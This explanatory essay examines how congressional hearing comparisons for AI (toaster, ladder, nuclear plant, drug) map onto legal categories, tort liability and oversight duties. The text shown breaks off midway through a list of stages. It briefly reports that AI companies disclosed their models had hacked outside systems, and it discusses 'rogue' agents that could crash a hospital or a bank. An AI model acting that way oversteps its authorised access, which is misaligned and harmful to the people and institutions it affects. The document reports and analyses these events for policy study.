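# How legislators' comparisons for AI shape legal categories, liability and oversight

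## What does it mean to put AI in a legal category?

Legislators who want to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide what kind of thing it is, and they often do so by comparison. They have described AI as a tool, a product, an agent, an employee and a weapon. Each of these descriptions, or framings, suggests an existing body of law. When AI injures someone, the obvious party to sue is the manufacturer if AI is like a product, or the employer if it is like an employee. The framing also affects who must monitor the system while it runs and who must be able to stop it.

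Choosing a legal category for AI is hard partly because one system can do many kinds of work. The leading systems rest on foundation models, which companies train on very broad data and then adapt to different jobs. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan writes that these models can function as speakers, tools and agents. A company could use the same model to correct the spelling in one contract and to negotiate the next.

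### Hearings, bills and statutes

Much of the United States Congress's work on legislation happens in committees, each responsible for particular subjects. Committees hold hearings, usually in public, to take testimony from witnesses. The Congressional Research Service, in *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026), sorts hearings into four types. Legislative hearings gather information for a possible bill, oversight hearings review how the executive branch carries out policy, investigative hearings look into alleged wrongdoing, and confirmation hearings examine the president's nominees. Comparisons for AI can come up in any of these hearings, but they have no legal force there. A committee doesn't have to produce a bill after a hearing, and if it does, its members don't have to base the text on the testimony.

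A bill is a proposed law. It becomes a statute, a law that courts apply, when both chambers of Congress pass it and the president signs it, or when Congress overrides a veto. Many bills never become statutes, and a bill may "die" if Congress has not acted on it by the end of its two-year term, according to Williams College's *How to Find U.S. Congressional Committee Hearings*.

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) is a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. If Congress passes it, people could sue AI developers in federal court under rules based on product liability. California's Assembly Bill 316 is already law, and judges there must apply it. As Ramakrishnan explains, it stops defendants in civil cases from using the AI's autonomy as a defence.

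### What a definition decides

A statutory definition sets what a word means within a statute, and that meaning can differ greatly from ordinary usage. In California, for example, a bumble bee is legally a fish for some purposes. The state's Endangered Species Act covers birds, mammals, fish, amphibians, reptiles and plants, but does not name insects. However, the Fish and Game Code defines a fish as "a wild fish, mollusk, crustacean, invertebrate, amphibian", or a part or egg of one, and a bee is an invertebrate. When the state's Fish and Game Commission made four bumble bee species candidates for listing as endangered, almond growers and other farm groups sued. In *Almond Alliance of California v. Fish and Game Commission* (2022), the California Court of Appeal ruled for the commission. The judges conceded that the definition was ambiguous and that people commonly take "fish" to mean something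 aquatic, but held that the commission could list any invertebrate.

The history of California's legal definition of "fish" should worry anyone drafting a definition for AI. The legislature added invertebrates to it in 1969, and the state agencies that supported the change gave starfish, sea urchins, sponges and worms as their examples. The state's Endangered Species Act came fifteen years later, and in a 2022 court case the old definition helped determine which animals the state could protect from extinction. California's Supreme Court declined to review the case. Its chief justice, Tani Cantil-Sakauye, wrote that declining did not endorse the ruling, and that the legislature could amend the law if it saw a need.

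The Department of Justice Canada advises drafters not to stretch a word beyond its ordinary meaning. Its example of what to avoid is the Canadian Criminal Code's definition of "cattle", which includes horses, mules, pigs, sheep and goats. Leaving a word undefined is also risky, because courts in many countries will then give it its ordinary meaning. The Institute for Law & AI, which published *AI is Like…*, points out that a judge might read "frontier AI", for example, differently from the experts who use the term.

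Durbin and Hawley's bill classifies AI in a single line, which defines a "covered product" as an artificial intelligence system. This classification has legal consequences because the bill's liability sections apply to covered products. The bill's definition of an artificial intelligence system also lists the word "tool" alongside "software" and "application", but no rules specific to tools follow from it.

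### Metaphor, analogy and classification

"AI is a weapon" can be a metaphor, an argument by analogy or a legal classification, and each has a very different legal effect.

A metaphor is a figure of speech that makes "an implied comparison between two things of unlike nature", according to a definition cited by the Institute for Law & AI. The institute's review collects 55 comparisons for AI, including a brain, an alien and electricity. A senator who calls AI a runaway train wants the audience to worry, but the comparison will not lead a court to apply railway law to AI.

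Someone who argues by analogy claims that one case resembles another in the respect that matters, so the law should treat the two alike. Which respect matters depends on the legal question. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, knives are like guns if the issue is weapons and like teaspoons if the issue is cutlery. Similarly, an AI system that books travel for a company might resemble an employee when the question is whether the company must honour the booking, and office equipment when the question is whether the system is entitled to holidays.

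Analogies vary in strength, and judges weigh them along with other reasons and are not bound by them. Each side in a dispute can usually find one. Artists who sued the makers of AI image generators called the models "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of existing pictures. Critics of this comparison replied that the models keep no copies and are more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting. The artists have a good copyright claim if the collage comparison is right, but if the inspector comparison is right, training a model may fall outside copyright law or count as fair use.

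A legal classification is a decision that AI belongs to a class defined in law, such as "product", so that the rules for that class apply to it. A legislature can make that decision in a definition, and a court can make it in a lawsuit. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot Character.AI. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*, the court did so by treating Character.AI as a product rather than a service. This early ruling did not decide whether the company was liable, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a verdict.

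Metaphors, analogies and classifications differ in what happens when the comparison is poor. A poor metaphor may mislead listeners, but it doesn't change anyone's legal rights. A judge can give a poor analogy little weight or reject it. A poor classification keeps its full effect until a legislature amends it or a court overturns it.

### Who pays for harm

Injury claims fall mostly under tort law, which lets a person who has been wronged sue the wrongdoer, usually for money. The claimant has to show that each part of the claim is more likely true than not.

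Someone harmed by an AI system can usually consider suing two parties, the developer and the deployer. The developer is the person or company that designs, trains or substantially modifies the system. The deployer, called the "operator" in some bills, is the one that puts it to use. A company that runs its own chatbot is both. A deployer can also become a developer. Under the AI LEAD Act, a hospital that bought a diagnostic system and substantially modified it would be liable as a developer for the harm it caused.

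Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. Courts compare the defendant's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, however hard the defendant tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* describes the leading case, in which a farmer's hayrick was in danger of catching fire. His attempt to reduce the danger made it worse, and the fire burned down his neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had done his best but still held him liable. A start-up that tests its AI system as well as it knows how could also be held liable if its testing falls short of reasonable care.

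Under strict liability, the defendant pays whether or not it took reasonable care. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, drivers have a duty not to injure others negligently, while people who blast with dynamite have a duty not to injure others "full stop". The claimant still has to prove that the defendant caused the harm. Strict liability for products also requires that the product was defective.

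Vicarious liability makes one person pay for another's wrong. In the standard case, an employer is liable in many circumstances for what employees do, as Morris explains in *Introduction to Tort Law*. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist on the job, the firm pays even if it chose and trained the driver well. The cyclist must still show that the driver did something wrong, and that requirement is awkward to apply to software.

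Ramakrishnan writes that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. No state court has clearly settled whether software is a product.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer sells an AI system that manages a hospital's stock of medicines. The system has a 30% chance of a serious failure, which would do $10 million of harm to patients. An extra round of testing would cut that chance to 5%.

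Expected harm is the probability of the failure multiplied by its cost. Without testing, it is 30% of $10 million, or $3 million. With testing, it is 5% of $10 million, or $0.5 million. The testing reduces expected harm by $2.5 million.

Judge Learned Hand gave a rule for such cases in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which Hylton (2024) cites as a point where theorists' work entered tort law. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

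B < P × L

where B is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. When a precaution only reduces the risk, P is the reduction: here 25 percentage points, which gives the same $2.5 million.

If the testing costs $2 million, it costs less than it saves, so a developer that skips it is negligent and owes the patients $10 million if the system fails. If the testing costs $3 million, it costs more than it saves, so skipping it is reasonable, and the patients bear the $10 million loss themselves if the system fails. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the loss in both cases.

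In this example, strict liability would not make the developer more careful than negligence would. If testing costs $2 million, the developer tests under either rule. Under strict liability, testing plus $0.5 million in remaining expected claims comes to $2.5 million, which is less than the $3 million in expected claims without testing. If testing costs $3 million, the total with testing rises to $3.5 million, so the developer skips it, as it would under negligence. Strict liability does shift the remaining risk, including the 5% chance of failure after proper testing, from the patients to the developer.

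The arithmetic also depends on everyone knowing the numbers. In a real negligence case, the patients would have to find out that the extra testing was possible and show that a reasonable developer would have done it, and the company would hold most of the evidence. One of the main practical reasons for strict liability is that patients don't have to prove this.

Strict liability also has an older moral justification. In the English case *Powell v. Fall* (1880), the court reasoned that someone who profits from a dangerous machine should pay for the damage it does, and that if the profits cannot cover the damage, the machine does the public more harm than good. Ramakrishnan objects that this ignores benefits the owner cannot charge for. Suppose the medicine system would earn its developer $2 million and bring the public a further $5 million in better care. With $3 million in expected claims,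 a strictly liable developer would keep it off the market, although the total benefits exceed the expected harm by $4 million. Defenders of strict liability, such as the law and economics scholar Steven Shavell, answer that the government should subsidise the benefits and leave the liability in place. Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could target such subsidies precisely enough for a technology with so many uses. That prediction seems right, but under negligence the patients would still be paying for benefits that go to everyone else.

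### Who must supervise

Tort liability mostly applies after someone has suffered harm. An oversight duty is a legal duty to test, monitor, supervise, report on or be able to stop an AI system, and a company can breach it before any harm occurs. California and New York have enacted statutes that require developers of the most advanced models to have safety frameworks and report incidents.

The five framings lead to different starting points on payment and supervision, though particular statutes and contracts can change them. In the table, "agent" has its legal meaning of someone with authority to act for another person, the principal. Engineers use "AI agent" for a system that pursues a goal through many actions with little human direction. Such a system is not necessarily anyone's agent in law.

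| Framing | First in line to pay | Who must supervise |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The person or company using it | The user |
| Product | The developer, as manufacturer | The developer |
| Agent | The principal, usually the deployer | The principal |
| Employee | The employer, usually the deployer | The employer |
| Weapon | The person or state using it | The user, and the authorities that control access |

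## Which comparisons do legislators make in hearings?

In congressional hearings on AI, members of Congress and witnesses have compared it to a ladder, a toaster, a nuclear power plant, a new drug and an atom bomb. Most of these speakers used the comparison to argue for a particular kind of law. Four hearings between 2023 and 2026 show the range of comparisons.

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of current AI. The official transcript is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). In 2025 a House committee held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians", mostly about competition with China. *Congress Asks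 Better Questions*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes from the video, so the wording of its quotations is less certain than an official transcript's.

On 16 September 2025 another Judiciary subcommittee heard from parents whose sons had died by suicide or come to serious harm after long conversations with chatbots (Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, 2025). The fourth hearing, on 30 September 2026, took place after AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

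### How to code a comparison

Researchers who study speech "code" it by labelling passages consistently so that they can compare or count them. Each comparison for AI needs three labels: what the speaker compares AI to, the feature the two supposedly share, and the rule the speaker wants as a result.

At the September 2025 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, called AI "a product, it's like a toaster or an automobile except it's intangible". He then compared a chatbot to a car without proper brakes. He said the companies were telling parents that they would not have hit the tree if they had driven more carefully. He argued that a driver is not at fault when the brakes are defective. Blumenthal concluded that whoever designed, made and profited from the product should be accountable, and that there should be a "duty of care".

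1. **The thing compared.** Blumenthal compares AI to a toaster and a car, both of which companies sell to the public in large numbers.
2. **The shared feature.** The maker controls the design, and a careful user can't make up for a bad one. Blumenthal also concedes a difference, that AI is intangible. The concession matters because the legal status of software is unsettled.
3. **The rule requested.** The maker should be liable. The standard is less clear, because a "defective" product suggests strict liability while a "duty of care" suggests negligence. A coder should record "maker liable, standard unclear" and not guess.

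Blumenthal told the parents that chatbot companies were defending themselves in court by calling a chatbot a service, which would put it outside product liability law. He used the toaster comparison to answer that defence and the brakes comparison to answer the suggestion that better parents would have prevented the harm.

Some comparisons do not lead to a rule. At the 2023 hearing, Blumenthal predicted that people would look back on ChatGPT as they now do on the first cell phones, "those big clunky things". He wanted to show how early the technology was.

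The table codes eight more comparisons in the same way.

| Speaker and date | AI compared to | Shared feature claimed | Rule requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montgomery, May 2023 | A tool | It can serve many purposes | Regulate particular uses, not the technology |
| Graham, May 2023 | A ladder | It may not work | Lawsuits against the maker, and safety standards |
| Graham, May 2023 | A nuclear power plant | It is useful, but too dangerous to build at will | A licence that an agency can take away |
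| Marcus, May 2023 | A new drug | It reaches a very large number of people | A safety review before release |
| Blumenthal, May 2023 | Packaged food | Its quality depends on its ingredients | Labels and independent testing |
| Clark, 2025 | A car with airbags | Buyers value safety | None on liability |
| Klobuchar, September 2025 | A doctor | People take its medical advice | Possibly licensing, certification or disclaimers |
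| Hawley, September 2026 | A product | Its maker can be reckless | Liability for reckless makers |

### Tools and products

Montgomery told the senators in 2023 that AI is "just a tool, and tools can serve different purposes". She then presented IBM's proposal for what it calls precision regulation, in which Congress would regulate specific uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. She gave elections as one example, where she wanted companies to disclose the data behind an algorithm and how well it performs.

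Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii doubted that Montgomery's approach would work. She pointed out that the same system can write a joke or produce material for election fraud, and she didn't see how regulators could use the approach to distinguish such uses. Her objection is strong for general-purpose models. A regulator can set rules for software that only screens job applicants, but the developer of a general chatbot doesn't know in advance what each user will ask for.

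Altman also called GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, "a tool, not a creature". He was answering a question about jobs and meant that people have a great deal of control over how they use it. He used the word "tool" again when Senator Dick Durbin asked about liability, saying that companies like his bear a lot of responsibility for the tools they release, but so do users and the businesses that build on those tools. He wanted a new legal framework but did not propose how to divide the responsibility.

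Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, accepted that AI is a tool but drew nearly the opposite conclusion from Montgomery's. If a ladder doesn't work, he said, "you can sue the people that made the ladder", and there are also standards for making one. Calling AI a tool does not settle whether the user or the maker should pay, because a ladder is both a tool for the person climbing it and a product for the company that sold it.

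By September 2025, speakers were mostly comparing AI to consumer products. A mother from Texas, who testified as Jane Doe, said that carmakers had added seat belts without stopping innovation, and asked for safety testing and outside certification before companies release AI products. Megan Garcia, a lawyer whose 14-year-old son Sewell died by suicide after months of conversations with Character.AI chatbots, reminded the senators that Congress had acted before on tobacco, cars without seat belts and unsafe toys. Durbin supported the AI LEAD Act by recalling his own campaigns against tobacco companies. He said that about 25% of schoolchildren used tobacco when he started and fewer than 5% do now.

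Comparing chatbots to tobacco supports a somewhat different case against a chatbot company than comparing them to faulty brakes. Faulty brakes are dangerous because they don't work as the maker intended, while cigarettes harm people who use them as intended. Several witnesses described chatbots as harmful when used as intended. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, testified that companies program them to keep users engaged rather than to put safety first. If he is right, the parents' complaint is about what chatbots are designed to do, and a chatbot that worked perfectly could still do harm.

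The car comparison can also support a very different policy. At the 2025 House hearing, a congressman worried that safety would slow the country down. Jack Clark, head of policy at the AI company Anthropic, answered that people buy cars because airbags and seat belts will protect them in a crash. He argued that safety had made the car market bigger and would do the same for American AI, and he asked for more federal testing of models and tighter export controls. He did not mention that American law has required seat belts and airbags in new cars for decades, so carmakers did not add them only to please customers.

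Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, came to describe AI as a product between 2023 and 2025. In May 2023 he asked whether AI would be like the printing press, which spread knowledge and liberty, or the atom bomb, and said he didn't know. At the 2025 hearing, which he chaired, he said AI was not a friend, a therapist, a pastor or a priest, and called it a way for companies to make profits. Two days later he wrote to five technology companies that chatbots were harming children and that "your company's products are responsible", according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025).

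In September 2026, Hawley put AI agents, in the engineers' sense of the term, in the same category, saying, "At the end of the day, they're a product." He said that if a company makes one "in a reckless kind of way" and it crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank, the people who made it should be responsible. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that he also mocked AI executives for saying "our product is out of control" and then denying responsibility for it.

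Hawley's rule requires recklessness, so it is narrower than his comparison to a toaster suggests. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known, serious risk, which is harder to prove than negligence. Someone injured by a defective toaster can often rely on strict liability. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at the hearing, recommended strict liability for serious physical injuries. Hawley and Ohm both wanted AI companies to pay, but a hospital suing over the same attack might win only under Ohm's rule.

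### Power plants, drugs and food labels

A second group of comparisons concerned permission to build or release AI. In 2023, Graham extended Hawley's comparison of AI to the atom bomb by also comparing it to nuclear power plants. The bomb had put a cloud over humanity, he said, but nuclear power could help with climate change. Companies need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to build a nuclear plant, and the commission regulates how they build it. Graham wanted an AI agency that could issue and revoke licences.

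Hawley's original question about the bomb had no legal conclusion. Graham's change to a power plant made the comparison much more useful to someone writing a bill, because a power plant has an owner, a site and a regulator. Altman and Marcus agreed with Graham that AI needed an agency. Montgomery disagreed and said existing regulators could act in their own fields, though she allowed that some AI tools might need a licence. Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker also supported a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

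Altman later narrowed the nuclear comparison. He told Hirono that licensing was meant for AI approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), not for what models could do at the time. AGI would be able to do most of the intellectual work people do. On that view, a developer of an ordinary chatbot would need no licence, even if the chatbot gave a user dangerous advice.

Marcus preferred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a model. A developer would make a "safety case" explaining why the benefits outweigh the harms, and outside scientists would review it before release. He also wanted an agency that would keep monitoring systems after release and could recall them. He gave the example of Auto-GPT, an early open-source program that gave a language model access to the internet and to source code. He said that before releasing such a program, someone should have to show that it won't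 cause cybersecurity problems.

Blumenthal suggested a much lighter measure, the equivalent of nutrition labels, which would tell people what had gone into a model and whether they could trust its output. Altman thought it was a great idea. Marcus agreed, but said that accurate labels would require developers to reveal more about their training data. A high test score shows little about how a model will handle new questions if its training data included the test questions.

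The US FDA regulates both food labels and drugs, but comparing AI to food labels leads to very different oversight duties than comparing it to drugs. A food company can generally sell an unhealthy cereal if the label is accurate, while a drug company needs the agency's approval before it can sell a new medicine. Food labels are a reasonable model for AI when users can judge the risk themselves. They would do little for patients if their hospital bought a badly tested AI system, since the patients would never see the label.

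The speakers also compared AI governance to different international bodies and agreements. Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Marcus suggested an AI safety equivalent of CERN, the European physics laboratory. Senator Chris Coons mentioned the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the science for governments. At the 2025 House hearing, Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman, proposed an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit what adversaries might do with AI "at the extremes". Only Altman's model uses inspectors to check compliance. He thought it workable partly because advanced AI depends on a limited supply of specialised chips.

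### Social media

Blumenthal, Durbin, Graham, Coons and Alex Padilla all cited social media in 2023 as a mistake they didn't want to repeat. Much of the discussion concerned Section 230, an American law that generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Graham explained it by comparing platforms to a billboard company. If he slanders someone on a billboard, that person can sue him, but Congress decided that they can't sue the company that put it up. He then described a mother who asked a platform three times to stop the bullying of her child, got no response, and could not sue after the child's suicide.

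The billboard is a poor comparison for AI because, as Marcus pointed out, AI systems generate content, while social media companies reproduce it. Altman agreed that Section 230 was the wrong framework and accepted that companies should have clear responsibility. He also told Senator Amy Klobuchar that AI "is not social media", because a person uses ChatGPT alone and its output has to spread by some other route.

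Altman's distinction is right about how content spreads, but a chatbot can harm the person using it without its words spreading to anyone else. In 2025, Matthew Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide, testified that ChatGPT began as a homework helper and became a "suicide coach".

### Friends, therapists and doctors

At the 2025 hearing, some speakers compared chatbots to people. Garcia said that an adult who had sent her son the same sexual messages would be in prison. Jane Doe recalled that a psychologist had not taken her son's case seriously because "this is a chatbot". She said that whenever she asked whether it would matter more if a person had done it, the answer was an immediate yes.

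These comparisons mainly show a gap in the law. Sending sexual messages to a child is a crime, but a court can't imprison a chatbot, and prosecutors may struggle to prove that any employee of the company intended the messages. Garcia asked Congress to regulate the companies rather than treat chatbots as people. Her requests included proper testing and a ban on access for children under 18.

Klobuchar asked whether chatbots should need licensing, certification or disclaimers "if they're going to start being doctors". Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association answered that a Character.AI chatbot had claimed to be a licensed psychologist, which he said should be illegal. He also wanted chatbots to remind young users regularly that they are not talking to a human. His proposals would exclude chatbots from the profession, whereas licensing one as a psychologist would treat it as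 a member.

At the House hearing, Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, showed a film clip of what he called a "rogue AI army". He said he was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to humans. As thezvi objects, nobody knows how to ensure either. Krishnamoorthi also did not specify who would be responsible for a violation. If it were the developer, the comparison to an army would have served only to frighten people, because the law would in effect treat AGI as a product with very demanding safety standards.

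### Leach's study of six hearings

Besides making comparisons, senators and witnesses tell broader stories about AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines these stories in six hearings on AI oversight that the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held in 2023 and 2024. The first was the May 2023 hearing, and the later ones covered principles for regulation, legislation, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. In all, 21 people gave 15 hours of testimony.

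Leach first sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, such as the technology industry, academia or the media. Leach then grouped the testimony into themes, coding whole statements rather than single words or sentences. Most coded passages were about three lines long. Leach found three "shared understandings" that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up.

One claim made in hearings is that AI will bring great benefits. Altman testified that OpenAI's tools might one day help cure cancer and deal with climate change, but said that current systems "aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's qualification. The computer scientist Stuart Russell estimated that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, which Leach calculates is 222 times the value of the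 American stock market. Leach thinks such promises make present harms seem justified by future benefits.

The second understanding is that AI is inevitable. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said the "AI genie is already out of the bottle" because the algorithms are public and anyone can send software around the world. Booker also said there was no way to put the genie back. Blumenthal compared AI development to the Gold Rush, with everybody trying to get to the gold and few law enforcers around, and predicted that development would not pause.

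Leach calls the third understanding AI nationalism, the belief that American companies are building technology that serves the country's values and interests. Rijul Gupta, chief executive of the company DeepMedia, warned senators against China's "state-driven approach" to regulation. Coons worried about AI that reinforces the values of the Chinese Communist Party, and wanted AI that would strengthen democracy and open markets. In September 2026, most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee also stressed the race with China.

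Leach argues that these stories make strong regulation look impossible or un-American. The genie and the Gold Rush support that argument less well than Leach suggests. Blumenthal complained that the Gold Rush had no rules, which is a reason to write some. In a June 2023 speech, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said Congress should move quickly because it is hard to put the genie back in the bottle once misinformation has reached a hundred million homes.

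*Artificial Intelligence and Metaphor*, by the communication scholar Jordan, uses Schumer's speech to show that metaphors "both clarify and steer". People who call a pandemic a battle, for instance, go on to talk about front lines and victory. Jordan is right that a metaphor makes some conclusions easier to reach, but the same metaphor can support different arguments. Dally used the genie to argue that it was too late to contain the technology, while Schumer used it to argue that it would soon be too late to contain the technology's effects.

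Leach's study has other weaknesses as evidence about comparisons. It codes themes and does not count analogies, so it can't show whether senators compare AI to tools more often than to products. Coding by theme can also hide a comparison. Leach discusses Montgomery's proposal for precision regulation under the theme of AI nationalism, because Montgomery wanted to avoid hindering innovation. But in the transcript, Montgomery bases the proposal on the claim that AI is just a tool, which has nothing to do with nationality.

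Leach is also openly critical of the AI industry, and this seems to have affected Leach's reading in at least one place. The paper states that neither Altman nor Blumenthal was willing to consider regulation that would slow AI development or limit the power of AI companies. But at the first hearing, Altman proposed, sincerely or not, an agency that could revoke a developer's licence, and Blumenthal said Congress should restrict or even ban some of the riskiest uses.

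The witness totals are inconsistent too. The methods section and the appendix give 21 witnesses, but elsewhere the paper says that 10 of 16 were industry representatives, which is 63%. Ten of 21 would be 48%. The appendix labels eight witnesses simply as tech industry and five more as having mixed or former ties to it. The paper's claim that participants "overwhelmingly" represented the industry therefore depends on how one counts people like Marcus, who is both an academic and a founder of AI companies. The quotations are still useful because anyone can check them against the transcripts.

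### Could someone count the comparisons?

No one seems to have published a count of how often members of Congress compare AI to a tool, a product, an agent, an employee or a weapon. A word search would give a misleading count, because senators often say "AI tools" and "AI products" without drawing any legal conclusion. It would also count Altman's "not a creature" as a comparison to a creature.

Two public datasets would make it easier to count legislators' comparisons properly. One of them, *CoCoHD* (Hiray, Liu and colleagues, 2024), covers 32,697 congressional hearings from January 1997 to January 2024, with transcripts for nearly all of them. It also lists the members and witnesses and how often each member spoke. A researcher could use it to compare how committees talked about AI with how they had talked earlier about the internet or social media. It doesn't include AI hearings after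 January 2024, and its coverage of earlier ones may be incomplete because official transcripts can take months or years to appear.

Hiray and colleagues tested their dataset by asking whether speakers in one House committee favoured fossil fuels, and their method would also suit research on AI. They used a list of energy words to select about 160,000 sentences from more than two million. Two people labelled each sentence in a sample of 1,000, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers then trained language models to label the rest. Of the 1,000 sentences, 291 were irrelevant even though they contained an energy word. A search for a word as common as "tool" would probably return a higher share of irrelevant sentences.

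Single sentences would be too short for coding comparisons. Blumenthal mentioned the toaster, the brakes and the duty of care in separate sentences, so a coder who saw only the first would miss the rule he wanted. *C-QUERI* (Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar, 2025) uses a better unit, the utterance, which contains one speaker's uninterrupted words. It divides the transcripts of 16,130 hearings into more than three million utterances and matches questions with their answers. In a manual check of 5,000 utterances, about 94% had the right boundaries.

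Their transcripts stop in April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, but researchers could run the same software on newer hearings. That would help test Leach's claim that senators pick up their ideas about AI from industry. In May 2023, however, Hawley mentioned the printing press before Altman said that AI could be "a printing press moment", and Blumenthal spoke of "AI tools" before any witness testified. Two examples prove little, but a dataset of matched questions and answers would show who usually introduces a comparison and who repeats it.

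It could also show whether the two parties make different comparisons. Rudra and colleagues trained a model to predict a questioner's party from the wording of the question alone. The model was right 59% of the time, eight percentage points better than always guessing the larger party. The model might do worse on questions about who should pay for harm from AI, since Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal and Durbin, both Democrats, all call chatbots products.

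## How does a comparison become a rule?

A comparison a senator makes in a hearing binds nobody. It can affect the outcome of a lawsuit only after a drafter turns it into a definition in a bill that gives an agency or injured people the power to enforce it. Courts then decide which new cases the definition covers. Over time, companies and regulators may organise so much of their work around the definition that changing it becomes expensive.

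### From the hearing to the courtroom

A judge can't tell from "AI is like a toaster" which systems a law covers, so the drafter names a class, such as the AI LEAD Act's "covered product", and sets a test for belonging to it. The toaster doesn't appear in the definition, and reservations such as Blumenthal's about AI being intangible may be lost too, because a judge applying a definition starts from its wording.

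The bill also needs an enforcer, and the comparison can strongly influence who that is. An essay from the Rockefeller Foundation contrasts calls for "an FDA for AI" and "an MPAA for AI". The first implies government approval, while the second implies self-regulation, because the Motion Picture Association of America is a trade body that rates its own industry's films. The foundation objects that both comparisons treat AI as a distinct industry, when it is a general-purpose technology used in many products.

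Three bills before Congress in December 2026, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model. Graham's comparison of AI to a nuclear plant and Marcus's comparison to a new drug both led to that kind of rule.

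After legislators write a rule, courts have to apply it to cases the drafters did not foresee. In 1916 a federal court in Montana had to decide whether the government could seize a car under a statute about wagons that carried liquor into prohibited areas. A car fell outside the statute if it was about a type of vehicle, but the type hardly mattered if the purpose was to punish people for transporting liquor. The court held that the statute did not cover cars. In *Structuring Techlaw*, Crootof and Ard (2021) use the case to illustrate what they call legally salient characteristics, the features of a technology that matter for a particular legal question.

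The Supreme Court faced a harder choice in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014). Aereo rented tiny antennas to subscribers, who used them to watch broadcast television over the internet. The company compared its service to a home antenna and a video recorder, which earlier courts had found lawful. The majority compared it to a cable company, which needs permission from copyright owners. The dissenting justices compared it to a copy shop that gives its customers a library card, which would have made the customers responsible for any illegal copying. Each comparison accurately described part of the service. Aereo lost and filed for bankruptcy within months.

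Crootof and Ard also point out that how a court frames a question can affect its answer. If a court asks whether Uber is a data company or a taxi service, it has assumed that one existing set of rules applies, and perhaps that only one does. It is more likely to conclude that the legislature should write a new law if it asks whether any existing category fits. Judges could make the same assumption about AI agents if they ask only whether the agents are products or employees.

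### How a category becomes entrenched

Suppose Congress classifies AI systems as products. Insurers then sell product liability policies to developers, hospitals sign contracts that assume the developer will pay, and the regulator hires product safety engineers. If a later Congress makes deployers pay instead, all of them have to redo their work, and many will lobby against the change.

In a passage quoted by the Institute for Law & AI, Crootof and Ard warn that an analogy which achieves an immediate aim may hide critical differences and establish an understanding with "dangerous and long-lasting implications". They want judges and legislators to explain why they chose an analogy and to re-examine it regularly. They also expect an early mistake to be more likely to be corrected if it hurts a small, concentrated and powerful group, because such groups organise more easily than large, scattered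 ones. On that reasoning, a rule that hurts five AI companies will probably be reconsidered sooner than one that slightly hurts millions of chatbot users.

In a 1926 case about a parent company's liability, Judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of legal metaphors that "starting as devices to liberate thought, they end often by enslaving it".

The 2026 article *Law Proofing the Future* argues that new technologies provoke wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that the resulting statutes are brittle and protect established companies. It recommends relying instead on the general principles of the common law, which judges develop case by case. This would avoid some bad definitions. But judges also extend the common law by analogy, and later courts have to follow many of their decisions, so a poor comparison can become entrenched there too.

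### Maas's five stages

Matthijs Maas, who wrote the review of AI metaphors for the Institute for Law & AI, starts well before any hearing. Maas describes five stages at which metaphors influence technology policy:

1. **Innovation.** Metaphors affect what engineers build and what investors fund. Describing the electric car as a "computer on wheels" may have helped to keep engineers interested after General Motors cancelled its EV1. In the Soviet Union, Marxist-Leninist philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines, and computers became "tools to think with" rather than "thinking machines". The Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987.
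2. **Research on effects.** Metaphors help to determine which disciplines study a technology. The comparison between software code and legal text encouraged legal scholars to study the social effects of code.
3. **The agenda.** Some framings get politicians' attention. Campaigners against blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines gained support by emphasising the injuries these weapons cause, but similar campaigns against "killer robots" have had less success.
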